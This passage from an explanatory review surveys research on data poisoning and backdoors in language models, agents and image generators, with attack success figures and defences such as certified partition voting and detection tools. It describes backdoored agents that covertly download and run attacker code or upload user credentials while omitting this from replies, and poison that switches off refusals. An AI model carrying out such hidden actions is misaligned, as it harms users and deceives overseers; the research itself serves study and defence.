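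In an appendix to the same paper, Souly and colleagues trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 reduced it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been through general instruction training. A little competing data can therefore undo the attack even when none of it contains the trigger. However, the test favoured the defender, because the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. Ordinary post-training did not remove the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues, even though the example answers used in that training were presumably all readable.

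### General damage depends on the mixture

An attacker may want to make a model worse at everything, and then all the clean data competes. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage in language models. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design and token budget, using perplexity on clean text:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\;\approx\; C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

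Here $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate, and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. The experiments used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, because a few hundred documents would hardly affect overall quality.

A model with one parameter $\theta$ shows what one might expect instead. Let the loss on clean data be $\tfrac12\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and the loss on poison be $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. Training on the mixture minimises

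$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tfrac12\theta^2+\varepsilon\,\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$$

The minimum is at $\theta=\varepsilon$, so the clean loss rises by $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$. If the attacker keeps the same number of poisoned documents while the developer collects ten times as much clean text, $\varepsilon$ falls about tenfold and the increase in clean loss falls about a hundredfold. Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent on $\varepsilon$ is generally 2 for any smooth loss around a well-defined optimum. The parameters move in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, it rises only with the square of a small movement.

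Their fitted exponents aren't whole numbers, so something in the problem can't be smooth in this way. They propose that the cause is data with rare but very large values. Suppose a learner caps extreme values to limit the harm from poisoning. A higher cap keeps more of the useful information in rare examples, but lets each poisoned example do more harm. The best cap depends on the poison rate, and balancing the two effects can give a fractional exponent.

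They solve this exactly for a simplified regression problem in which a number $q$ describes how rare the extreme values are. The damage grows as $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$ when there is plenty of clean data for every parameter, and as $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$ when the number of parameters grows in step with the data. At $q=2$, these exponents are 1 and 0.5, so a poison rate 100 times lower reduces the damage 100-fold in the first case but only 10-fold in the second. The reduction is smaller in the second case because a handful of clean examples for a parameter can't outweigh even one poisoned example. A lower rate therefore reduces only how many parameters are affected.

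A rare trigger looks like an extreme version of this second case, since it has no clean examples. Halder and colleagues don't make this connection, but it would explain how their results and those of Souly and colleagues can both be right. The extension to language models is less certain than the mathematics. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts like the cap, but they describe this as a modelling hypothesis. Their language model runs also varied the poison rate within matched token budgets, so the poison count changed with the rate and the effects of the two can't be separated.

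### Backdoors that make an agent act

Models easily learn to produce gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests a harder behaviour, in which an agent that works through a computer's command line downloads and runs the attacker's program. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The post-training data was all clean and included about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, about 9,400 preference pairs for DPO, and 200 command-line tasks for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task.

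At a poison rate of 0.1%, the backdoor survived all three stages. The strongest version was triggered by a certain kind of file path, which occurs naturally in users' requests. After GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and on 50.9% of single attempts. When the trigger was a rare string, it did so on 10.5% of prompts and 1.8% of single attempts. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file path, the share of prompts on which the command ran at least once in 32 attempts was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the next largest, and 92.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

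In the 4-billion-parameter models with the file path trigger, supervised fine-tuning raised the backdoor's average success rate within 32 attempts from 30% to 92%. This stage had taught the models the format for issuing commands. DPO and GRPO then barely changed the success rate. A developer who checked only the pretrained model could have missed most of the problem, because one of the three training runs had a success rate of just 1.3% at that stage.

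Poisoned documents that stated the attacker's rule as a fact in ordinary prose worked far better than sample conversations in which an assistant followed the rule. With the file path trigger, the sample conversations reached only 3.2% in the largest model. The researchers think prose gives the model a belief it can apply in new settings, while clean conversations easily overwrite a habit learned from poisoned ones.

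The test prompts may explain why the rare string did worse than the file paths. The file paths appeared in requests to set up a system, where downloading and running a program is a plausible step. The rare string appeared in unrelated jobs, such as checking a log, and the researchers had removed any requests to download or install something. Clean training had given the model a better answer to those jobs, and that answer may have competed with the poisoned one, even though nothing in the clean data competed with the string itself.

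At lower budgets, the attack almost disappeared. These are results after GRPO for poison written as prose, with one training run per row:

| Parameters | Trigger | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison rate | Success in 32 attempts | Success in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | rare string | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4 billion | rare string | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
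| 4 billion | rare string | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion | rare string | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 0.6 billion | rare string | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 1.7 billion | file path | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 4 billion | file path | 100 billion | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% | 0.00% |

All five runs with 250 documents failed completely, across both triggers and three model sizes. These documents were only about 200 tokens each, so the run with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison with the gibberish attack. That run had about 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough for gibberish, but the agent ran the command in fewer than one in a thousand single attempts. The figure of 250 documents doesn't carry over to this behaviour, just as it didn't to the hidden tool call in fine-tuning.

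The table can't show whether a different constant applies to agents. With 50,000 poisoned documents, success within 32 attempts was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in models of increasing size. The poison rate doesn't predict these results either, since the middle-sized model had the highest success. Chance differences between runs are a likely cause. At a poison rate of 0.1%, success ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across three runs of the largest model with the rare string. Answering the question would take repeated runs with a fixed number of poisoned documents and varying amounts of clean data.

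### What nobody has tested at frontier scale

The largest of these models had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to insert the same few hundred documents. That follows if the number of documents required stays constant well beyond the range they tested.

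The number of documents needed might rise in larger corpora because the poisoned documents would be farther apart. In the largest corpus tested, 250 documents are on average about a billion tokens apart. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, they would be 40 billion apart. When Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, the backdoor slowly weakened. At much longer distances, the effect of each poisoned document might fade before the model reaches the next. But larger models might retain more from each one, and in the agent experiments, vulnerability rose with model size up to 4 billion parameters.

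Whether a backdoor would survive full commercial post-training is just as uncertain. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites Souly and colleagues as evidence that backdoors survive fine-tuning and DPO, but Souly and colleagues never tested the gibberish backdoor against those steps, and they list realistic post-training as future work. Many developers also train on higher-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and the effect of this on poison is unknown.

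Academic groups can't afford to run these tests at full size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless backdoors to their own large training runs at several poison rates, then check which ones still work in the finished model.

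## What can poisoned fine-tuning data make a language model do?

Fine-tuning is much cheaper than pretraining, so researchers have tested a wider range of target behaviours. These range from speaking badly of a product, in any words, to issuing one exact command. The attacks with the two strictest goals, a chosen code suggestion and a fixed command, used hundreds or thousands of poisoned examples, but getting a model to answer requests it should refuse takes surprisingly few.

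### Sentiment about a name

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, first attacked a classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 67,439 ordinary examples and 50 poisoned ones (0.07% of the data). The poisoned examples were negative sentences that contained a chosen phrase, such as a film title, and were labelled positive. The classifier then labelled every negative test sentence with that phrase as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

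A victim who noticed the problem could search the data for the film title and delete the poisoned examples. To prevent this, the researchers designed poisoned examples that never mention the phrase. The problem has two levels, like the one of Alice and her company accounts:

$$\min_{D_{\text{poison}}} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(D_{\text{clean}}\cup D_{\text{poison}};\theta)$$

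Here $\theta^*$ is the model the victim gets by training on the clean and poisoned data together, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ measures how far that model is from doing what the attacker wants. Solving the problem exactly would require retraining the model for every candidate set of examples. Wallace and colleagues instead simulated a single training step and calculated how swapping each word in a poisoned example would change the result. They started with examples that contained the phrase and replaced words until none of the phrase was left. The attacker doesn't know the victim's parameters, so the researchers averaged these calculations over several clean models and tested the poison on newly trained ones.

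With 50 of these concealed examples, the classifier mislabelled 49% of the negative sentences that contained the film title. Concealment therefore roughly halved the attack's success, but it made the poison hard to remove. Wallace and colleagues tried two ways of ranking suspicious examples. Both easily found about half of the poison, but finding 90% required inspecting a large part of the dataset. Stopping the training early weakened the attack but made the classifier somewhat less accurate.

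Generated text was harder to control than a label. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments to make it write negative things about a brand of phone. Fewer than 50 poison examples had no effect, even when they named the phone. With 150 concealed examples (0.3% of the data), nearly 20% of the model's continuations were negative.

### A stance on a topic

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* tests whether higher poison rates produce a stronger bias. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from 2023, to be negative about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. A second language model scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1. The original model's answers averaged 0.13. The table gives the scores for five methods, averaged over the three topics.

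| Method | What activates it | 5% poison | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on negative answers written by GPT-4 | the topic | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuning on negative answers written by Llama 2 | the topic | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| DPO, with the negative answer preferred | the topic | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Several trigger words that must appear together | chosen words | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
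| A trigger built into the model's internal word representations | chosen words | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Only some of the methods produced stronger attacks as the poison rate rose, although the paper concludes that this is the general pattern. Poisoning 5% of the data with answers from GPT-4 worked as well as poisoning all of it, while poisoning even 50% with answers from Llama 2 had practically no effect. The researchers suspect that GPT-4's answers were better training data. If so, an outsider who can poison only 5% of the data could do about as much damage as a malicious developer who controls all of it, provided the poisoned answers are well written.

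An average score of 0.4 could mean that a minority of answers were scathing or that all of them were mildly critical, so these scores can't be read as success rates. It was much easier to make the model negative than positive. The model already spoke well of all three topics, so the most positive result was a score of 0.10, barely below the original 0.13.

The attacks did little harm to the model's general ability. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, generally stayed within 0.05 of the original 0.46. The researchers also tried two defences. One fine-tunes the suspect model to smooth out irregularities in its internal activity, and the other compares the model's output with that of a clean model and replaces suspicious words. Both reduced the bias, but with either a large drop in ability or a lot of extra computation.

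### Requests the model should refuse

A backdoor that switches off refusals gives the attacker little control over the wording of the answer, but it can work with few poisoned examples. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, about 30 were enough for a success rate of 80% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

One likely reason is that the model can already write the harmful answer and only has to stop refusing. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that attacks on a model's safety training often succeed by changing just the first token, so that the answer opens with agreement instead of an apology. The model then writes the rest from what it learned in pretraining. By contrast, the poison has to teach the model every token of an unfamiliar command.

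Clean behaviour is harder to judge for this target than for the others, because models sometimes comply with harmful requests even without a trigger, as they did in *ToxScreen*.

### Insecure code suggestions

A code completion tool suggests how to continue a line that a programmer has started. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) tried to make such tools recommend insecure options, such as an encryption mode that leaks information about the encrypted data. They attacked two models, one based on GPT-2 and the other an older kind of network. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's code, because the trigger is a situation that arises naturally, such as a programmer choosing an encryption mode.

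The poison consisted of ordinary code files with a few lines added. In 800 of them, an added line chose the insecure option. To target a single project, the attacker also marked these 800 files with something typical of that project, such as its standard opening comment, and added 800 unmarked files that chose a secure option. This taught the model to suggest the insecure option only inside the targeted project. Where necessary, the attacker added 800 more files that used the same software library for other purposes, to keep the model accurate on those uses.

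In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker fine-tunes the finished model on these files. When the attack targeted no particular project, the insecure encryption mode went from being the GPT-2 model's top suggestion in 0% of cases to 100%. When it targeted one project, the share rose from 0 to 73% in that project and was near zero elsewhere. In one case study, the model's confidence in the insecure option outside the target project fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, because it had learned from the unmarked files to choose securely. In the case studies, the model's accuracy on other code dropped from 92.6% to between 91.1% and 91.6%.

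In the weaker version, the attacker can only add files to public projects that the developer will use as training data. For targeted attacks of this kind on GPT-2, Schuster and colleagues used 3,000 insecure and 3,000 secure files, and repeated the identifying feature 11 times in each insecure file. This suggests that an attacker without access to the model needs more poisoned data for a targeted effect.

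An attacker could fairly easily get data into such a tool's training set. Developers usually chose training projects by their number of GitHub stars. About 600 stars put a project among the top 5,000 in Python, and some services claimed to sell stars.

### A hidden tool call

The most precise target is in *SilentCall*, where an agent has to issue a fixed command that uploads the user's credentials. The attacker is the model's publisher, and the trigger is the date. The agent behaves normally until a chosen year, then starts adding the malicious command to the one the user's request calls for.

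Each training conversation had two copies. The benign copy had an earlier date. The poisoned copy had a later date and the extra command, but its reply to the user was unchanged, so it didn't mention the upload. After fine-tuning, the agent issued the command on at least 99.6% of prompts with the trigger and at most 0.6% of those without it. In 95 to 97% of cases, it issued the command alongside the legitimate one. In the main test, none of its replies mentioned the upload. The original model mentioned the command more than 90% of the time when shown it in a conversation. The fine-tuned model had learned to omit the upload just by imitating the training replies, without any reward for secrecy.

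As described earlier, no run reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whereas about 30 were enough to switch off refusals with 80% success. Success also depended heavily on the random seed. Four runs that differed only in their seed, each with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer couldn't have told from the loss which runs had produced a working backdoor.

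The researchers conclude that success depends on the poison count, not the poison rate. The count clearly matters, but their runs can't rule out an effect of the rate. The smallest benign set had 795 examples, so every run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples had less poisoned data than benign data. Every run with a poison rate below 15% had at most about 560 poisoned examples. Success also rose with the rate overall, from none of the 18 runs below 15% to all four runs above 65%, although it dipped in between. The experiment didn't include the kind of case an outside attacker would more likely face, such as 1,000 poisoned examples among 100,000 benign ones.

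As noted earlier, the behaviour usually stayed hidden only if there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones. When the poison outnumbered them, just 7 of 27 successful models kept the command to at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. A simple calculation suggests why the change comes where the two numbers are equal. The two copies of a conversation differ only in the date and the extra command. With $N$ poisoned and $B$ benign examples, a model that had learned the command but ignored the date would issue it with probability

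$$\frac{N}{N+B}$$

The tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. A model that had learned nothing about the trigger would therefore always issue the command if poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones ($N > B$), giving a 100% success rate, and would never issue it if $N$ were smaller than $B$. The paper doesn't give this explanation, but its results fit it. Among successful models trained with 795 benign examples, the median model issued the command on 94% of prompts without the trigger. With 3,181 benign examples, the figure was 0.3%.

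An attacker needs enough poison to teach the command and at least as much benign data to hide it. With too little benign data, the poisoning would show in ordinary use. When it is well hidden, standard tests also miss it. Four benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy did not distinguish the poisoned models from a benign model fine-tuned in the same way.

Three other methods did detect the backdoor:

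- Someone who has the model's weights can sample its output at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable outputs more common. At the highest temperature tested, the poisoned models issued the command on 2 to 4% of ordinary prompts, and the benign models never did. This only works if the tester can recognise a malicious command.
- A site that distributes models can measure how far fine-tuning has moved the weights. The poisoned models had moved further than benign ones, but the comparison requires a benign model trained with the same recipe, which the attacker might misreport.
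- Anyone running the agent can check each command before it is carried out. A small classifier flagged suspicious commands, and a language model then read the conversation to decide whether the most serious ones were justified. Together they caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. Since every malicious command was the same, this says little about how well the method would catch others.

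### Proving that a small attack fails

Someone who downloads a finished model can only look for signs of a backdoor, but a developer who controls the training can also prove that a given number of poisoned examples can't change a particular answer. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) showed how to do this for classifiers by splitting the data into separate parts, training one model on each, and taking a vote of their predictions.

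A rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content. If the rule depended on anything else, such as the example's position in the dataset, adding one example could shift many others into different parts. The training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random seed. Adding or deleting an example then affects only one model, and so at most one vote.

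Suppose there are 101 models, and they vote 70 to 31 that an email is spam. If an attacker adds 19 examples, each in a different part, and each one changes a vote, the result is 51 to 50 and the email is still spam. A twentieth changed vote makes it 50 to 51. In general, with $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the answer is safe against

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

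additions or deletions, less one in some cases where a tie would go to the runner-up. Here that is 39 divided by 2, rounded down to 19. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part and affect a second model. The same vote is therefore certain to survive only nine alterations.

This number, called a certificate, holds however clever the attacker is, because it is calculated for the worst case, in which a single poisoned example completely controls the model trained on it. A real attack may need far more poisoned examples. If changing each model's vote took 30 examples, overturning the 70 to 31 result would take 600 instead of 20. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data.

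Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Even a unanimous vote is safe against only about half as many changes as there are models, so a stronger guarantee requires more models, each trained on less data. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 changes on handwritten digits, which are easy to learn, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs.

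*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) tried to improve this trade-off by using each example to train several models, in a structured way that yields better certificates. There may not be much more to gain. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from little data, voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

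The method looks impractical for pretraining. Certifying against 250 poisoned documents, which were enough for the gibberish backdoor, would require at least 500 models, each pretrained on one five-hundredth of the corpus. The method is more realistic for fine-tuning, since all the models can start from the same pretrained model.

### Why free text is harder to certify

A spam filter chooses between two answers, while a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about $10^{470}$ different 100-token answers. If the models voted on whole answers, almost every one would write something slightly different, so no answer would win by enough votes to give a useful certificate.

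Voting on one token at a time avoids this, but each token depends on the ones before it, so a certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine stay the same. An attacker who changes the second token can change everything after it.

It is also less clear what a certificate should guarantee, because many changes to a text are harmless, such as opening a recipe with "First" instead of "Start by". Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, which means the attacker can't change any token, from validity, which means the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output, even if the wording changes in other ways.

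Targeted Partition Aggregation calculates how many votes an attacker must change to make a chosen token win. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 60 votes for A, 30 for B, 10 for C and none for the harmful token H. Moving 16 votes from A to B makes B win by 46 to 44, so 16 changes are enough to break stability. For H to win, the attacker must move 30 votes from A to H, which leaves A, B and H tied on 30, and then one more from A or B, for a total of 31 changes, nearly twice as many. The general algorithm likewise repeatedly takes votes from whichever tokens are in the lead.

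For a harmful phrase, Ghitu and Wicker repeat this for each token, assuming the model has already produced the earlier part of the phrase. They take the smallest of these numbers as the certificate for the whole phrase. This is safe but probably too conservative, since the attacker has to win the vote on every token, not just the easiest one.

Token-by-token voting is slow because all the models must finish voting on one token before any can start on the next. Voting on blocks of 5 to 20 tokens is faster, but longer blocks split the votes again.

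Ghitu and Wicker tested the method on an agent choosing between software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid tool call. This figure is a lower bound on what any attack would need, whereas the 250 documents reported by Souly and colleagues were enough for an attack to succeed.

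The certificate guarantees only that poisoning won't change the answer, and the answer can still be wrong. The combined models chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data, and all 500 models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could affect every vote. Running the models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but reduced the median certificate to 163 examples and the accuracy to 54%.

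Longer text was much harder to certify. For assistants trained by DPO on human preferences, Ghitu and Wicker used 20 models, which limits any certificate for stability to about ten changes. Across three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, they could certify that an average of about six tokens would stay the same if one training example was changed, and less than one token if nine were. Certificates for validity covered more tokens, ruling out a given unsafe answer for 20 to 25 tokens against one change and 8 to 9 tokens against nine. But they apply only to that exact answer, and a paraphrase might serve an attacker just as well.

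Voting also helped against an attack much too large for any of these certificates. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to promote targets such as a company or a politician. A single model trained on all the data showed the attacker's behaviour in up to 48.9% of cases. With 20 models voting, the rate stayed below 6% for every target. Each of the 20 models should have had about the same poison rate as the single model but only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, so the number of poisoned examples might matter more than the rate. The voting itself could also explain the improvement, because it rejects behaviour that only a minority of the models show at any one point.

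## How are image generators poisoned?

In language models, clean text protects against poison mainly when it covers the same subject. This is easier to see in image generators, because each training image has a caption and mostly affects prompts that resemble that caption. To change what a model draws for "dog", an attacker mainly has to outweigh the clean pictures of dogs, not the rest of the dataset.

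### Learning to remove noise

Most of the image generators in this research are diffusion models. In training, software adds random noise to a captioned image, and the model has to predict the noise. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, give the loss in a form that simplifies to

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y)\big\rVert^2,\qquad z_t=\alpha_t z+\sigma_t\epsilon$$

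Here $z$ is a compressed version of the image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $y$ is the caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of the noise. The step $t$ sets how much image and how much noise go into the mixture. Suppose $z$ is the single number 2, the noise is −1, and the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. The model receives 1.0 and should predict −1. Many other pairs would also give 1.0, so the model has to rely on what images with that caption usually look like. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's prompt. A misleading caption therefore trains it to remove noise in a way that leads to the wrong picture.

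### Few images per concept

*Nightshade* (2023) challenged the view that datasets for image generators are so large that poisoning them requires millions of images. It counted the images per concept in LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of about 600 million captioned images that was then in wide use. More than 92% of the concepts in the captions each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images, or fewer than 240,000.

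Their attacker can submit captioned images and experiment on a public image model, but has no access to the victim's training. The crude version of the attack is to caption pictures of cats as dogs, which took 500 to 1,000 images and which anyone looking at the data would notice. Nightshade instead starts with a real picture of a dog, $x$, and an accurate caption. It then looks for a small change $\delta$ to the pixels:

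$$\min_\delta\ \big\lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x_{\text{cat}})\big\rVert^2\quad\text{with }\delta\text{ too small to notice}$$

$F$ is the part of the model that turns an image into internal features. A person still sees a dog, but the model receives the features of a cat with a caption about a dog. The attack picks captions closely tied to the concept and cat pictures that resemble one another, so the poisoned images vary much less than clean pictures of dogs and all push the model in the same direction.

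The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a leading open model in 2023, by continuing the finished model's training on 100,000 clean images plus the poisoned ones. With 50 poisoned images, 70 to 80% of the pictures it generated for the attacked concept showed the wrong thing, and with 200, more than 84% did. A concept found in one caption in a thousand would have only about 100 clean images in such an update, compared with 200 poisoned ones. The result is good evidence that poisoning works when developers update a model on new data, but weaker evidence that it works during the original training run.

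Another of their findings matters more for the original run. The number of poisoned images needed grew with the number of clean images of the concept, staying at about 2% of it. A concept with 10,000 clean images would need about 200 poisoned ones, and a concept with 240,000 would need about 4,800. By contrast, the number needed was nearly constant for the gibberish backdoor in text, whose trigger had no clean examples to compete with. Even 4,800 images would be 0.0008% of LAION-Aesthetic, though nobody has confirmed the 2% rule at that scale.

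Poisoning "dog" also affected "puppy" and "wolf", and the effect weakened as concepts became less related. Attacking 250 concepts at once made the model worse at drawing in general, even for prompts that mentioned none of them. At 100 images each, 250 concepts would take 25,000 images, a quarter of a 100,000-image update.

### Poison as protection for artists

The researchers offer Nightshade as a way for artists to protect their work. A website can ask AI companies not to collect its images, but a company can ignore the request. If many of those images are poisoned, ignoring it becomes risky. The researchers suggest, for example, that Disney could poison its pictures of Cinderella. They released the tool for Windows and Mac. Paradowski (2025) reports in *Light in the darkness* that people had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, another protection tool, more than 8.8 million times by June 2025.

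The researchers argue that the tool would still be useful if companies learned to detect it, because a company that filtered out the poisoned images would leave out the images whose owners objected. This argument fails if the company can clean an image and then train on it, which Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) set out to make possible in *LightShed*. Because the protection tools are public, the team could produce their own poisoned examples and learn what the alterations look like. Their system recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones.

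*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how the removal works. A neural network learns to reproduce only the alteration to an image, without the image's content. If the detail in its output exceeds a threshold, the system classifies the image as protected and subtracts the output from it. The paper attributes the method's success to the regular structure of these alterations, and explores less regular ones that might be harder to isolate. Better alterations would not protect the copies of images that companies already have.

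The result is less reassuring for a developer worried about malicious poison, because an attacker who used a private method on 100 images would give the defender few examples to learn from. But Foerster and colleagues report that a single model could recognise several protection schemes, so a private method might still be detected if it left similar traces.

### Adding a logo to everything

Nightshade replaces one concept with another. An attacker may instead want the model to draw what the user asked for, with something added. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, came across this effect while testing simple mislabelling. They took images that did not show garbage trucks, making up 10% of a ten-class dataset, added a small patch to each, and captioned them as garbage trucks. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the whole dataset.

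When asked for a garbage truck, the model drew something else with the patch on it 54% of the time. Another 19.4% of the time, it drew a garbage truck with the patch, a combination that appeared nowhere in its training data. If the ten classes were about equal in size, poisoning 10% of the dataset meant that about half of the images labelled "garbage truck" were poisoned. The share of wrong objects is therefore close to what a model would produce by matching the frequencies in its training data. The patch was more common in the output than in the data, and at a poison rate of 1% it appeared mostly on correctly drawn objects. Pan and colleagues suggest that developers can defend against poisoning by training a model on suspect data and looking for patterns that its output exaggerates.

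Jang and colleagues turned a similar effect into an attack. They fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. The model then put the toy in its pictures whatever the prompt. Because no word in the captions corresponded to the toy, the model apparently learned that every picture should contain it.

In their scenario, a company wants exposure for its logo. It takes a collection of high-quality images, uses an image model to blend the logo into objects where it looks natural, leaves the captions alone, and shares the collection online for others to fine-tune on. The researchers also tested versions in which the logo should appear only for certain prompts. These are the shares of generated pictures that contained the logo after fine-tuning on a set of Midjourney images:

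| When the logo should appear | 1% poison | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| for any prompt | not tested | not tested | not tested | 10.5% | 25.6% | 45.0% |
| with a common phrase asking for high quality | 6.5% | 45.5% | 51.5% | 65.0% | not tested | not tested |
| for one type of everyday object | 8.5% | 48.5% | 61.0% | 78.5% | not tested | not tested |

Without a trigger, every clean image in the dataset competes with the poison, which probably explains why the attack needs so much of it. With a trigger, 5% poison worked as well as 100% without one. The attacker added the trigger phrase only to the captions of images with the logo, so the poison made up nearly all the examples of that phrase. The version without a trigger suits an attacker who publishes the whole dataset, but not one who can only add a few images to somebody else's.

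People who reviewed 25 altered and 25 original images rarely picked out the altered ones, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, flagged them about as often as it wrongly flagged the originals. Filters that check whether an image matches its caption don't help much either, since the caption is still accurate. GPT-4o did find the logo when the researchers showed it several images together and asked about the whole set, but they considered this too expensive for large datasets. Models fine-tuned on pictures from a poisoned model also drew the logo.

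### Changing which features occur together

An attacker can bias a model without adding or replacing any one thing. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, changed how often two features appear in the same image, while keeping each feature as common as before. One of their examples uses CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels for features such as "high cheekbones" and "male". The attacker replaces photographs that have just one of the two features with photographs that have both or neither, in equal numbers. If it moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the dataset each way, the proportions change as follows:

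| | Before | After | With $\varepsilon=0.29$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.26 | $0.26+\varepsilon$ | 0.55 |
| Male only | 0.29 | $0.29-\varepsilon$ | 0 |
| High cheekbones only | 0.32 | $0.32-\varepsilon$ | 0.03 |
| Both features | 0.13 | $0.13+\varepsilon$ | 0.42 |

The poisoning leaves the share of male faces at 42% and the share with high cheekbones at 45%, so checking how common each feature is would not reveal the attack. But every man now has high cheekbones, and the correlation between the two features has gone from about −0.24 to 0.94. Researchers increasingly use generated images as a substitute for private medical records, and a model trained on poisoned images could learn a false link between a diagnosis and a patient's sex.

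The correlation was weaker in the generated faces than in the training data. Mohus and colleagues trained ten clean and ten poisoned copies of two generators. Poisoning raised the average correlation from −0.06 to 0.16 in a diffusion model and from −0.14 to 0.44 in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to draw images and a second to tell them from real ones. The researchers suggest that training favours realistic pictures over exact statistics. Errors in the classifiers that labelled the generated faces may also have hidden part of the effect.

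For this control, the attacker has to move 29% of the dataset each way, which means replacing 70,170 photographs, or 58% of the training set. The attacker also has to know what the dataset contains. The replacements came from a held-out set of about 40,500 photographs, so the full attack would have had to use many of them repeatedly. For another pair of features, the researchers varied the attacker's share of the data and found a statistically significant effect when that share exceeded 10%.

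The poisoned GANs produced the features about as often as before, but they scored significantly worse on a standard measure of image quality, which could reveal the attack. Mohus and colleagues argue that a real victim would have no clean model for comparison. As a defence, they propose measuring the association between every pair of labelled features and breaking up the suspiciously strong ones. With 1,000 features, that means checking 499,500 pairs, many of which will have strong associations for innocent reasons. The check would also miss any unlabelled features.

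### Backdoors that need control of training

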